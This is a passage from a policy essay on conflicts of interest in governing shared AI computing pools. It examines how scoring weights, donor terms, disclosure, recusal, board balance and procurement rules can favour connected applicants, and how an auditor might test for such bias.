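The more visible bias favours established research groups and has nothing to do with companies. The pilot pays for machines but not for people, so its organisers expect applicants to have research funding already, which established groups usually have. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71 percent of users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023, and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

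### How the weights can decide the winner

Suppose the invented pool scores each project out of ten for scientific merit and for readiness. Project A, from a university, gets 9 for merit and 4 for readiness, because the team has a very good idea but has not yet tested its program at scale. Project B, from the robotics start-up in which one of the directors has a 10% stake, gets 7 for merit and 8 for readiness. The pool has room for only one of them.

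| Weight on merit | Weight on readiness | A's total | B's total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 8.0 | 7.2 | A |
| 66.7% | 33.3% | 7.3 | 7.3 | Tie |
| 60% | 40% | 7.0 | 7.4 | B |

A leads by two points on merit and B leads by four on readiness, so they tie when merit gets two-thirds of the weight. A board could easily defend 70 percent, which favors A, or 60 percent, which favors B, and most members would probably treat the choice as a detail.

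The director can leave the room when the board discusses B, as the rules require, and the minutes will show that she had no part in the award. But if she helped to choose the 60 percent figure a year earlier, she still helped to decide the award. This can happen without her planning it. Someone who runs or invests in start-ups may sincerely think that projects should be ready, and the pool does lose time when they aren't.

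Donors already set criteria of this kind. Microsoft says that for its larger clusters in the NAIRR pilot it prefers projects that can start immediately and keep the GPUs fully busy. The pilot's own reviewers also consider readiness, one of six criteria that the organisers list without weights. Microsoft's preference makes sense for an expensive cluster, but it suits long training runs by experienced teams better than work done in bursts, such as repeatedly testing a model and studying the results. A group that had already worked on Microsoft's credits would find the preference easy to meet.

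The pilot's start-up allocations are a partial remedy. They give a team up to three months on one machine after a review of at most two weeks. Team A could use one to test its program and then reapply with a higher readiness score. This would help only if computing time were still available by then.

In the pilot's Deep Partnerships track, a company has much more control over the subject of the research. UCF's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025), a notice to staff at the University of Central Florida, says that Microsoft planned to support up to three projects with credits worth up to $3.5 million each. The maximum total, $10.5 million, is slightly more than half of what the company first promised the pilot. Microsoft welcomed all proposals but was particularly interested in drug discovery, new materials and chip design. It later named seven finalists, of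 which three work on neurological diseases, two on materials and two on chip design.

Every finalist was therefore in or close to an area the company had picked. Many researchers with other interests had probably read the notice and not applied. The projects look worthwhile, and one aims to speed up the search for treatments for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. But the company's choice of areas still affects the public pool, because reviewers can compare only the proposals they receive.

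### Matching, reading and refusing

Projects that reviewers approve do not always get computing time. When NSF announced the pilot's first 35 projects in 2024, its director said that reviewers had judged 50 favourably but that there were not yet enough resources for all of them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. The other 15 had to wait or go without, and no public account explains how officials chose the 35.

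Providers have their own reasons to prefer some projects. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), based on interviews with developers of 14 open language models, found that supercomputing centres seek model developers as partners because a big training run helps prove that a new machine works. If a centre's representative sits on the matching committee, a team training a large model may seem a better fit than a chemist with a modest simulation.

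A match can also change the value of an award. A project on a university machine gets hours, while one on a commercial cloud usually gets a sum of money to spend there. Sochat and Milroy report that one group of researchers ran up a $4,000 cloud bill while waiting for processors that never became available. Sochat and Milroy think cloud companies probably also give priority to customers who spend more, although the companies do not publish how they decide. If they are right, a researcher with free credits may be waiting behind paying customers.

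When company staff read proposals, rejected applicants probably have the most to lose. A successful team has to publish, so a company that reads its plan gains a few months at most, but a rejected team's idea is known only to the team and the people who read the application. This could matter a good deal if a chip-design proposal went to a company that designs its own chips, as Microsoft does. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, points out that the parent companies of the largest cloud providers supply, compete with and invest in their cloud customers. Nobody has shown that a donor to a computing pool used an applicant's idea.

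Of the ways bias could enter, refusals are the hardest to document. No pool publishes a list of projects that a donor declined to host, and outsiders cannot tell whether a project that found no provider was refused or applied when the machines were full. The known conditions on donated resources are fairly mild. Cloud companies often ask recipients of research credits to publish openly, which most academics want to do anyway. In 2024, the NAIRR Pilot told teams expecting commercially valuable results to find a provider that could accommodate them.

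A donor is most likely to turn away critical studies of its own product. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that universities need enough computing capacity of their own to test companies' claims without depending on those companies. But a right to refuse is sometimes reasonable. In *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, Klosowski (2026) argues that a university that lends its machines should be able to put its own researchers first and limit outside work, since it pays for the electricity and staff. Klosowski runs an AI infrastructure venture, so he has a stake in such arrangements too. If a provider gave its reason for each refusal, others could see whether it was short of staff or disliked the topic.

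### When the free credits end

A donation can influence research after the award is over. Sochat and Milroy, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, write that a cloud company that gives credits to a research group can expect a profitable relationship to follow. They doubt that this always happens, because a grant is spent once and a professor may have little influence over what the university buys.

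The reason is the price of cloud computing. In late 2025, Amazon charged between $55.04 and $92.46 an hour for a machine with eight H100 GPUs rented on demand, and $31.46 for one reserved in advance. The 50,000 A100-hours in the strong request would be about 25,000 hours on H100s, or 3,125 hours on one of these machines. Repeating the work would cost about $98,000 with a reservation and between $172,000 and $289,000 without one. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which 85 percent of academic AI researchers had no budget for cloud computing.

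Such a laboratory cannot really be locked in, because it has no money to keep paying. It is more likely to lose access, and with it the software and data formats it built around one company's service. Microsoft's Deep Partnerships show how quickly this can happen. Researchers could apply until 15 September 2025 and had to use the credits by 15 June 2026, so a winner had less than nine months to spend up to $3.5 million. Every project also received access to Microsoft Discovery, its platform for research with AI agents.

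Depending on a commercial supplier is sometimes cheap. The public data service that wanted a year of OpenAI tokens expected to use 50 million input tokens and 75 million output tokens a month. At the prices in its request, that comes to $1,375 a month for about a million users, or roughly a seventh of a cent each. Many universities could afford that. But the supplier sets the price and can withdraw an offer to universities altogether. Google did something similar with storage. In 2021 it announced that it would replace universities' unlimited free space with 100 terabytes, which forced them to delete data and restrict use, according to a researcher quoted in Times Higher Education's *Reconsider reliance on US tech companies, universities warned*.

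Favouritism could take the form of private discounts. Cloud companies negotiate prices with each customer, as *How to Regulate the Cloud* describes, so a donor could offer a connected laboratory a good rate after its credits ended and quote everyone else the list price. The pool would have no record of the discount. No such case is public, though one would be hard to discover. Lavinda also found that six of the ten programmes she studied did not say how long free access would last.

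### How an auditor would test for bias

An auditor would mark each application as connected or unconnected on the day it arrived, then sort them by review score. Within each narrow band of scores, such as 7.0 to 7.5, the auditor would compare the success rates of connected and unconnected applicants. This is simpler than Li's method, but it relies on the reviewers' scores being fair.

Suppose that, at equal scores, 30 of 50 connected applicants win computing time and 100 of 200 others do. The success rates are 60 percent and 50 percent. In a fair pool of this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five, so although the gap looks like favouritism, a careful auditor could not report it as a finding.

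To know how many applicants would be enough, the auditor has to choose two error rates. The usual choices are a 5 percent risk of announcing a bias that doesn't exist and an 80 percent chance (called *power*) of detecting one that does. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the standard bell curve. The number needed in each group is then:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

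The two products in the middle measure how much each group's results vary by chance. The gap is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of applicants needed. Detecting a gap between 55 percent and 50 percent would take about 1,560 applicants in each group. Detecting an effect as small as the one Li measured, which would raise a 20 percent chance to 20.6 percent, would take about 70,000 in each group.

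A young pool will have trouble reaching even 385 connected applicants. Allen and Taufer put the number of teams and educators that the NAIRR pilot supported in its first two and a half years at about 900. If half of all applicants had succeeded, about 1,800 would have applied. With so many unconnected applicants for comparison, the auditor would need fewer connected ones, but still about 215, or 12 percent of the total. With only 40 connected applicants, the auditor could expect to notice a difference only if the pool funded at least 71 percent or so of them, compared with 50 percent of the others.

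The number of connected applicants depends on how "connected" is defined. If a small research gift from any donor counts, a pool with 25 donors may have hundreds of connected applicants. That gives the test a larger sample but mixes trivial ties with serious ones, so the average could hide a strong bias towards a few companies' partners. Separate results for shareholdings, employment and gifts would be more informative, though each group would be smaller.

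The comparison would also miss the director's influence on project B, because at a 60 percent weight B has the higher total and wins under the rules. To find this kind of bias, the auditor would recalculate each round with other reasonable weights and count how often a connected applicant gains or loses a place. This doesn't require a large sample, because the result for each round is exact. It can show that the weights helped connected applicants, but not that anybody chose them for that purpose.

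Both tests depend on records that a pool must start keeping in its first round. It needs to keep refused applications, a separate score for each criterion, and a dated note of who proposed the weights. It also needs to record the ties that applicants and decision-makers had at the time, because people sell shares and change jobs. The matching committee's records should show how many hours each project asked for and received, on which chips, and which providers passed it over and why. Hours and waiting times can reveal smaller differences than approvals and refusals alone, so even a pool with only 60 connected applicants might learn something from them.

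Lavinda's work suggests adding the date on which a team first uses its allocation. Seven of the ten programmes she examined reported no measure of use or results. Her own team had been awarded 25 places on an AI service, but after 18 days her university still had not told her whether the team could use them. A well-connected laboratory with a helpful computing department could start in a week, and it may also get the hours that slower teams never use.

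Four pools with 100 connected applicants each could combine their results to run a test that none of them could run alone, if they compared applicants within each pool and all used the same definition of a connection.

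## Do disclosure, recusal and balanced boards work?

An audit can find bias only after a project has used its computing time. Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to prevent bias by requiring board members to declare their stakes, recuse themselves, wait before taking a related job, or share the board with people who have other interests. These rules help less than their popularity suggests. Recusal works well for single applications but seldom covers decisions on general rules, and disclosure can make people bolder in pursuing the interests they declared.

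### Disclosure

Disclosure means telling colleagues or the public about a stake so that they can allow for it. This works only if they can judge how much the stake has distorted the advice, and if disclosing it does not distort the advice further. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both conditions in an experiment with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005).

Their 147 students played either estimators, who guessed what each jar was worth, or advisers. Estimators saw a jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined it closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggestion. In one group the advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. In the other two they earned more when it was too high, and in one of these a note in large type told the estimator so. Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called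 *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages:

| Advisers earned more for | Advisers' suggestion | Estimators' guess | Estimators' error | Estimators' pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4, but estimators discounted them by only about $2.50 more than they did without disclosure. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect. They may also feel freer to mislead listeners who have been warned, which Cain calls *moral licensing*.

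The jars held $18.16 on average, so the estimators who knew about the conflict were almost exactly right as a group. Students tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice pushed them towards the truth. But the individual guesses of those who knew about the conflict varied more, and they earned less. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) avoided this problem by using house prices, which people judge better. In the dissertation's account of that experiment, advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested $236,137 when they did not disclose this and $255,394 when they did. Sunita Sah repeated the experiment in 2019, and her advisers also exaggerated more after disclosing, but she found little or no effect on the accuracy of the people they advised. The evidence that disclosure leads advisers to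 exaggerate more is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms the people they advise.

Disclosing a conflict of interest may also make advice harder to refuse. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes experiments in which people chose between two dice, one worth more than twice as much in expected prizes as the other. Most advisers who gained from the worse die recommended it. Of the choosers, 52 percent followed advisers who hid their interest, and 81 percent followed those who disclosed it, despite trusting them less. Choosers did not want to deprive the adviser of a reward, and in related experiments they did not want to seem to be accusing anyone of bias. Compliance fell from 84 to 52 percent when a third party revealed the interest instead, and from 88 to 50 percent when choosers could change their minds after the adviser had left.

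Something similar could happen on a board that meets every month. If the chip maker's research head discloses that her company makes the chip under discussion, a colleague who then argues for another chip may seem to be questioning her honesty. Sah's results suggest that the board's secretary should circulate everyone's stakes in writing and that members should record their views before hearing the research head's. Sah's subjects were mostly strangers making small choices, so the size of the effect on a real board is unknown.

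Reviewers may ignore the conflicts of interest that authors disclose. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at a medical journal, covering 1,480 manuscripts and 838 reviewers, in which only some reviewers were sent authors' declarations. Reviewers who saw the declarations gave an average score of 2.74 out of 5, and the others gave 2.70. When authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85, so if anything the reviewers who knew about the conflict gave higher scores. Some of those papers may have deserved their scores, but the reviewers had said that conflicts mattered and that they could correct for them.

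Some laboratory studies are more encouraging, finding that disclosure reduced bias when listeners learned how good past advice had been or could punish a bad adviser. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that these results carry over to medicine, because the experiments made lying too easy to spot. Advisers often knew the narrow range that contained the true answer, so any advice outside it was plainly dishonest, whereas most real bias is unintentional and hard to prove. Their doubts apply equally to a computing pool, where a reviewer may never find out which of two good proposals was better. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, argue that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients, but a pool's applicants cannot take their proposal to a rival board.

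Disclosure helps most when people can still avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, paid advisers to help others guess the number of filled dots in a grid. When advisers could not avoid a conflict, those who disclosed it overstated the number by 92 dots on average, compared with 29 for those who did not. In a second experiment, advisers could choose between a payment that rewarded high guesses and one that rewarded accurate ones. Without disclosure, 63 percent chose the conflict, compared with 33 percent of those who knew they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of people who guessed within 10 dots of the correct number rose from 14 to 35 percent.

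A pool should therefore tell candidates, before they accept a seat, that it will publish their interests, because shareholders can still sell their shares then. Sah makes the same point about timing. A cloud company's employee cannot remove the conflict as easily, since the pool often wants her because of her employer. Publishing her interest would still give an auditor a record of it, even if publication never changed a vote.

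### Recusal

Telescope time, like computing time, is scarce and is lost if unused. The National Radio Astronomy Observatory (NRAO) asks panels of mostly outside scientists to judge proposals for its American radio telescopes. A reviewer has a potential conflict if she is named on the proposal, is related to one of its authors, belongs to the same department as one, or has worked with, taught or studied under one in the past five years. Any other reason to doubt her own fairness also counts. A panel member with a conflict cannot read the proposal or hear it discussed.

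The rules loosen as decisions become more important. The panels' chairs form a committee that recommends who gets time, and NRAO says that rigorously enforcing rules on every kind of conflict at its meetings is "impractical". The only conflicts it always enforces rules on are being named on the proposal and doubting one's own fairness. Members may collectively identify other conflicts, and the person concerned then leaves the room. This is probably because a few senior astronomers know most of the applicants. A computing pool's matching committee would face a worse problem, because each provider's representative has a stake in every project that might run on the provider's machines.

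Even the observatory's director must withdraw from the final review of a proposal if he has a conflict, and a named deputy then leads it. Staff must record and justify any change the review makes to the committee's programme, and send that record to the president of the organisation that runs the observatory. A pool whose director allocates some discretionary time could copy these rules directly. NRAO's *Conflicts and Confidentiality in the Review Process* also forbids reviewers to upload proposals to AI services. Pools have an extra reason for such a ban, because a reviewer who uploaded a proposal could be passing it to a donor whom the panel had excluded.

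All of these rules apply to one proposal at a time. The director with a stake in the robotics start-up could obey them all and still have helped to decide how much readiness counted, which made the start-up win. American law partly allows this kind of influence. According to the Department of Health and Human Services, outside experts on federal advisory committees may take part in a matter of general application that affects their employer, as long as it has no "special or distinct effect" on the employer except as one of a class.

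The difficulty is deciding how small a class can be. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a call for grant applications is open to all universities but still has a distinct effect on the adviser's own, which is one of very few with the right facilities. A pool could apply the same test to its priorities. If twenty firms make chips that suit a proposed type of model, the chip maker's research head is one of a class, but if only two do, she should stay out. Canada's stricter test would keep her out in both cases, since even a hundred funded companies were too few to count as a broad class under it.

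The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, apply recusal earlier in the process. Their *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars members of oversight boards from taking part in a decision that could directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of an employer or paying client. For example, if a study concerns a government programme that a contractor runs, the contractor's employee may not review the study's work plan, because changing the plan could change the findings. By the same reasoning, a part-owner of a start-up that intends to apply should not help to set the weights.

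The Academies' policy describes such conflicts as uncommon because their boards mostly give general direction. They would be common on a computing pool's board, where general direction includes deciding which chips to buy. Repeated recusal can break down, as it did at Canada's clean-technology fund. A standing committee of directors without conflicts, like ICANN's, would therefore suit a pool better.

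### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period temporarily bars former officials from working for those who gained from their decisions. It is meant to reduce the incentive to favor future employers while in office. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations also restricts officials before they leave, requiring them to recuse themselves from matters that affect the finances of an employer with whom they are seeking a job.

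Post-employment restrictions are often narrower than the name suggests. The Code of Federal Regulations (2003) barred former senior officials for two years from helping to represent someone in person on a matter they had worked on, but it did not stop them from taking a job with the party involved. Under such a rule, an engineer could leave a shared computing pool for a chip maker and advise its sales team from the office, as long as he did not attend its meetings with the pool.

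The evidence on whether waiting periods change decisions consists mostly of individual cases, which show the gaps in the rules better than their benefits. ICANN's 12-month rule would not have stopped its former chair or its former chief executive from taking the jobs they later took in the domain business, but neither case shows whether officials with a waiting period decide differently while in office. A researcher would need to compare decisions before and after a rule took effect, and count the good candidates who turned down the post because of it.

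A sensible waiting period for people who govern a shared computing pool depends on how long the benefits of their decisions last. An allocation in the NAIRR pilot lasts a year, so a year may be enough for someone who only reviews proposals. Buying machines ties a pool to one maker's chips for longer, so whoever chose them should wait longer.

The rule does not suit staff on loan. The engineer on a two-year loan from a cloud company to the invented pool's ministry expects to go back, and barring his return would end the loan. The rule for officials with a prospective job fits him better, because a right to return is surely an arrangement about future employment. Under that rule, he would have to stay out of matters that directly affect his company. But the ministry borrowed him to draft the rules on who may apply, which affect his company and many others, so he raises the same problem as a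 director who votes on weights.

### When nobody without a conflict will do

Some expertise may exist only among people with a stake. The National Academies bar anyone with a relevant conflict from the committees that write their main reports, unless they judge the conflict unavoidable and publish it. Their report *A Vision for the Manufacturing USA Program in 2030 and 2035* (2026) names two committee members admitted under this exception. Manufacturing USA is a network of research institutes that government and industry jointly support. Carroll Thomas chaired one institute's board and sat on another's, and Thomas Kurfess held posts at several. The Academies said the committee needed current experience of working with the institutes, and that they could not find anyone available with equivalent experience and no conflict.

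This requires the institution to defend an appointment in public, by name, instead of leaving critics to discover the tie. The weakness is that the Academies judge their own search. They do not say whom they approached, and they give nearly identical reasons for appointing the two members, which suggests that the explanation could become boilerplate.

A pool could use this practice and also list the kinds of people it had considered. Many people know how large clusters behave, including retired engineers and staff at foreign supercomputing centres. The chip maker's research head might still be the best choice for a question about chips that will go on sale in three years, but a pool seems less likely to need her to set the rules on student access.

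### How many company members are too many?

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write many American standards. Under its best-known safeguard, the *balance rule*, no interest category should make up a majority of the committee that votes on a standard, or more than one-third if the standard concerns safety (ANSI, 2025). Committees must consider at least three categories, namely producers, users and people with a general interest, and may not invent new ones to get round the limit.

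Each member's category, including a consultant's, depends on the business of their employer or sponsor. Members must also disclose other funding in case it changes their category, so a professor whose laboratory depends on a chip maker's grants could count as a producer. The EU's AI committee, by contrast, does not require consultants to reveal their clients.

Enforcement is mild. A committee that lacks balance must try to recruit others but can keep working, and nobody has to test whether one interest dominates unless an interested party complains in writing. According to ACUS's 1989 study *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees*, the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". The Act does not define that balance with a number.

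A board can meet a limit on company seats and still have a company majority at some meetings. Suppose the invented pool expands its board to 15 seats and gives five to company people, which is one-third and so meets the stricter ANSI limit. The quorum, the smallest number of members who can hold a valid meeting, is eight. Company members have travel budgets and a business reason to come, so all five attend.

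| Other members present | Company votes | Company votes if one recuses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 7 |
| 4 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 8 |
| 5 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
| 10 | 5 of 15 | 4 of 14 |

With only three others present, the company members have a majority even after one of them recuses herself. If the rules stop counting her towards the quorum once she leaves, the seven who remain cannot vote. A company majority need not be rare. If each of the ten other members attends half the time, independently of the rest, the companies will have an outright majority at nearly one meeting in three. At 70 percent attendance, it would be about one in 22.

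The limit on company members therefore has to apply to those present at a meeting as well as those appointed. On a board of 15 with five company members, a quorum of 11 would guarantee that at least six members without company ties attend. Keeping company members to one-third of those present would be much harder. If all five attended, all 15 members would have to be there, and with a quorum of eight the board could have only two company seats. ANSI lets members who miss a recorded vote cast theirs before or after the meeting, which restores the balance but counts the votes of people who did not hear the argument. The simplest rule would be to pass a motion only if most of the members present without company ties also support it. At a meeting of eight that included all five company members, the companies would then need to persuade two of the other three.

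Company members do not always vote together. A chip maker and its main rival will disagree about which chips to buy. They are more likely to agree on how much of the budget should go to commercial services, where a combined majority would matter.

### Choosing people by lot

Limits on seats leave open who should fill them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draws lots among volunteers to choose the voting members of its nominating committee. The committee proposes one candidate for each open leadership post, and other bodies confirm the choice.

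BTW Media's *The NomCom Lottery and the Insider Pool* describes how a nominating committee is chosen by lottery. Before the draw, the chair publishes a numbered list of volunteers, the exact method and the public source that the random numbers will come from. Once the numbers appear, anyone can repeat the calculation. The draw selects ten voting members, no more than two of them from the same main employer or other affiliation, and the community has time to challenge the result. Volunteers must qualify through their work in the organisation, for instance by having served as a working group chair or secretary in the past three years.

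A company can't choose its delegates or know in advance whether it will have any. A firm that employed half the volunteers could expect five of the ten seats if there were no limit, but the limit allows each firm two at most. The IETF's document on who may volunteer includes calculations of the risk of capture with and without the limit.

Drawing a nominating committee by lot works best when many people volunteer. *Second Report on the RFC 8989 Experiment* records 266 qualified volunteers for the 2022–2023 committee, up from 116 the year before, and says the reason for the increase was unclear. Each volunteer had less than a 4 percent chance of a seat. A computing pool might find only a dozen people able and willing to judge candidates for its board. If it drew ten of them, each would have an 83 percent chance, and a company with two employees on the list would almost certainly get at least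 one seat. Five companies with two employees each could fill the whole committee, because the limit on members applies to each employer and not to the industry.

The pool's users are a more promising source of names because there are many more of them. A pool could draw a small nominating committee from its project leaders, with one member per university. Each member would have only a small stake in future allocations, and the committee would choose directors but not make awards. Large research universities would probably still dominate the draw, because most users of national computing resources work there.

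### Should company people sit at all?

Most of the arguments about company seats come from other public bodies. Canada's Parliament favored full membership when it required the board of the country's clean-technology fund to represent business. Engineers' societies also defend company votes on standards committees. The best argument for full membership is that a director with a vote has a legal duty to the pool and has to answer for a bad purchase, while an outside expert can give advice without having to answer for the result.

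On US federal advisory committees, the ethics rules that apply to a member depend on how she is appointed. An expert who serves in her own right, as a "special government employee" (SGE), must obey many federal ethics laws, but someone who sits as a "representative" need not, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Appointment to Advisory Committee as "Representative" versus SGE* (2003). A representative may argue openly for her company. This is honest and may help her colleagues, but it is a poor reason to give her a vote on a scarce resource.

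The EU took a middle position for EuroHPC by letting its private members attend the main board without voting. At California's stem cell agency, board members from institutions eligible for grants similarly kept their seats but stopped voting on awards. The argument for this arrangement is that a board needs companies' knowledge, such as why a program will run badly on a particular machine, and companies can share it without voting.

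Board members can also influence decisions without voting. The National Academies' policy for oversight boards warns that members may defer too much to a colleague whose employer pays for the work. The risk grows with that person's seniority and with the institution's dependence on the money. A non-voting vice-president from the pool's largest donor might sway a board more than a voting professor does. If she gave her evidence and left before the discussion, the board would keep most of the benefit of her expertise.

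Don Moore, who ran the coin-jar experiment with Cain and Loewenstein, comes closest to saying that company people should not sit on these boards at all. In *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, an article for clinicians, he said that people should look more at "eliminating" conflicts "and not just disclosing them". Sah also wants institutions to remove conflicts where they can. The NAIRR pilot already does this on its two governing bodies, where only federal agencies have seats. The argument is that if even well-meaning people cannot correct for the bias their interests create, and their colleagues cannot correct for it either, the only reliable remedy is to remove the interest.

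Moore was talking about medicine, where a doctor who gives up a consulting contract keeps the same knowledge. A pool that excludes all chip makers' employees from its board may lose some knowledge it needs. It could recover much of this by sending written questions to several rival firms, which would also reveal disagreements that a single company member might not mention. Excluding these employees does less to reduce dependence on large donors, since officials will call a large donor before they change the rules, whether or not it has a board seat.

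## Which outside checks would work for a computing pool?

Outside checks work best for a computing pool when they happen before computing time is used. An official can block a purchase or refuse a donor's terms in advance, but an auditor who arrives two years later cannot recover the hours that the wrong projects have used. The checks that worked at older bodies also depended on conditions that a new pool may lack, such as a regulator with legal power or complete meeting minutes.

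### Firms that advise on a purchase and then make the sale

American procurement officials have long dealt with companies that help the government decide what to buy and then want to sell it. They call this an *organisational conflict of interest*. The firm itself would profit from the sale, so sending a different engineer to the meeting doesn't remove the conflict. Congress named three kinds in a 2022 Act, and three federal agencies then proposed definitions, which appear in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025). The binding rules are in *Organizational and Consultant Conflicts of Interest* (2026), a chapter of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchases.

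*Biased ground rules* arise when a firm's work on one contract lets it shape the requirements or scoring for another. Suppose the pool pays a chip maker to specify its next 4,000 processors, and the firm requires a chip-to-chip communication speed that only its own products reach. This may be innocent, since engineers tend to specify what they know. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a firm that writes complete specifications for existing products may not supply them for a reasonable period, lasting at least as long as the first production contract. In one of the regulation's examples, a company that prepares the performance criteria for an information technology purchase should be excluded from the first hardware contract that follows.

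*Unequal access to information* means that a firm has seen government information that its rivals have not. A cloud company whose staff help with matching can see which kinds of project wait longest and which machines are full. When the pool next buys cloud time, the company can tailor its bid to those shortages. The 2025 proposal would use *firewalls* to separate the staff who saw the information from those who prepare the bid, and officials would have to consider every other remedy before disqualifying a bidder. A firm's ordinary experience from earlier government work would not count as an unfair advantage. The existing rules also require an adviser who receives other companies' secrets to sign agreements to protect them and use them only for the purpose for which they were shared. These requirements are stricter than those for donors' staff in the NAIRR pilot's published procedure.

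*Impaired objectivity* means that a firm has a reason to give biased advice. If the pool hires a cloud company to advise on whether to buy machines or rent more cloud time, an honest answer could lose the company a customer. The regulation bars firms from evaluating their own offers, or a competitor's, without safeguards. In another of its examples, a contractor that helps an agency process licence applications should not advise the applicants during the work or for a reasonable time afterwards. Almost the same rule would work for a pool, where a firm that runs the application system should not sell help with writing proposals.

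The exceptions matter as much as the rules, because a pool that refused all advice from suppliers would buy badly. Several companies may help refine a specification as representatives of their industry and still bid, provided that government staff supervise and control the work. A pool could therefore show a draft to five rival chip makers and let all five compete. But the ministry needs somebody who understands the draft well enough to notice when a requirement rules out four of them. Rivals may also agree on some points, such as that the pool should buy more chips.

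These rules apply to contracts, including those with non-profits, so they could cover a university that runs a pool under contract. By their terms, they do not cover gifts or the cooperative agreements that NSF has used for research networks. A cloud company that donates credits makes no bid, so there is no competition for the rules to protect, although its gift may determine which service hundreds of researchers learn to use. The 2025 proposal would also have exempted purchases of commercial products, which include most GPUs. If an adviser's own contract limited its future sales, that limit would presumably still apply. A pool that wants the protection therefore has to write it into its charter and extend it to donors.

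An agency head can waive the rules by deciding that applying them would not be in the government's interest. The request must be in writing and describe the extent of the conflict, and both the request and the decision go into the contract file. The regulation does not require officials to publish either document, but a pool could easily publish both.

The legal text is being revised, but the conflict rules have kept their number so far. The 2025 proposal would have moved them from subpart 9.5 of the regulation to a new subpart 3.12, but they were still in 9.5 in the official text of March 2026. Most agencies now work from interim wording, which the Defense Department adopted for Part 9 on 17 February 2026, according to DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9*. That wording, in *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the subpart number, the rules and the examples.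 In September 2026 the FAR Council proposed a permanent version of Part 9. It took comments until 19 October and gave no date for a final rule, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

### How synchrotrons divide control

Scientists had to share scarce machines with companies long before AI computing pools existed. One such machine is the synchrotron, a ring in which circulating electrons give off intense X-rays. Dozens of experimental stations around the ring use the X-rays at once, for work from drug design to metallurgy. As with processor time, station time used by one group is unavailable to others, and unused time is lost.

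*Cooperative Stewardship* (1999), a National Research Council committee report, reviewed how the United States managed its synchrotrons, neutron sources and high-magnetic-field laboratories. It found that the existing arrangements had been satisfactory since the early 1980s, but that rapid growth in the number and variety of users was straining them. The report recommended making one federal agency, the *steward*, responsible for the core of each facility. At a synchrotron, the steward would pay to build, run, maintain and upgrade the ring. Other agencies, universities and companies could join as *partners* and pay for stations around it.

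At the Advanced Photon Source in Illinois, groups that built stations, including an association of drug companies, used most of the time on them but had to leave at least a quarter for outside scientists. Scientists who publish their results use the Department of Energy's facilities for free, while companies that keep their results secret pay the full cost. A drug company can therefore pay for a large share of the time on one station without gaining control of the facility's storage ring or anyone else's station.

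A computing pool could copy this division fairly closely. The government would pay for the core, meaning most of the processors, the network between them and the staff, and a company could add a section of machines in return for a share of that section. The model fits donated hardware in a public building much better than donated cloud credits, because a donor of credits has more bargaining power. A station is useless without the ring, so the partner needs the steward more than the steward needs any one partner. Cloud credits run on the donor's own machines, and the donor can switch them off without losing anything.

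The model also depends on an agency that can pay for the core every year. According to the National Academies' summary, the committee recommended it because costs were rising, management was complex and users had become more varied. The committee was not trying to limit company influence, so the success of these facilities is only indirect evidence that the model prevents capture.

### Proposals for public computing

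The most detailed early proposal for an American pool was *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021), by Daniel Ho and colleagues at Stanford. They suggested starting with existing federally funded research centres, but thought a public-private partnership governed by federal officials, academics and people from technology companies might work better in the longer run. A chip maker's representative on the governing board would vote on purchases from her employer unless the charter gave those decisions to someone else.

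Two other suggestions from Ho and colleagues would limit the harm from conflicts of interest. Every academic entitled to lead a research project would receive a basic amount of computing time without competing for it, and would apply only for more. Reviewers could not favour a friend's laboratory in allocating the basic amount, because everyone eligible would get the same. Ho and colleagues also wanted the government to test a publicly owned machine while it bought cloud credits, because they estimated that commercial clouds would cost several times as much for steady use. Their reason was cost, but a public machine would also give officials an alternative if a donor left.

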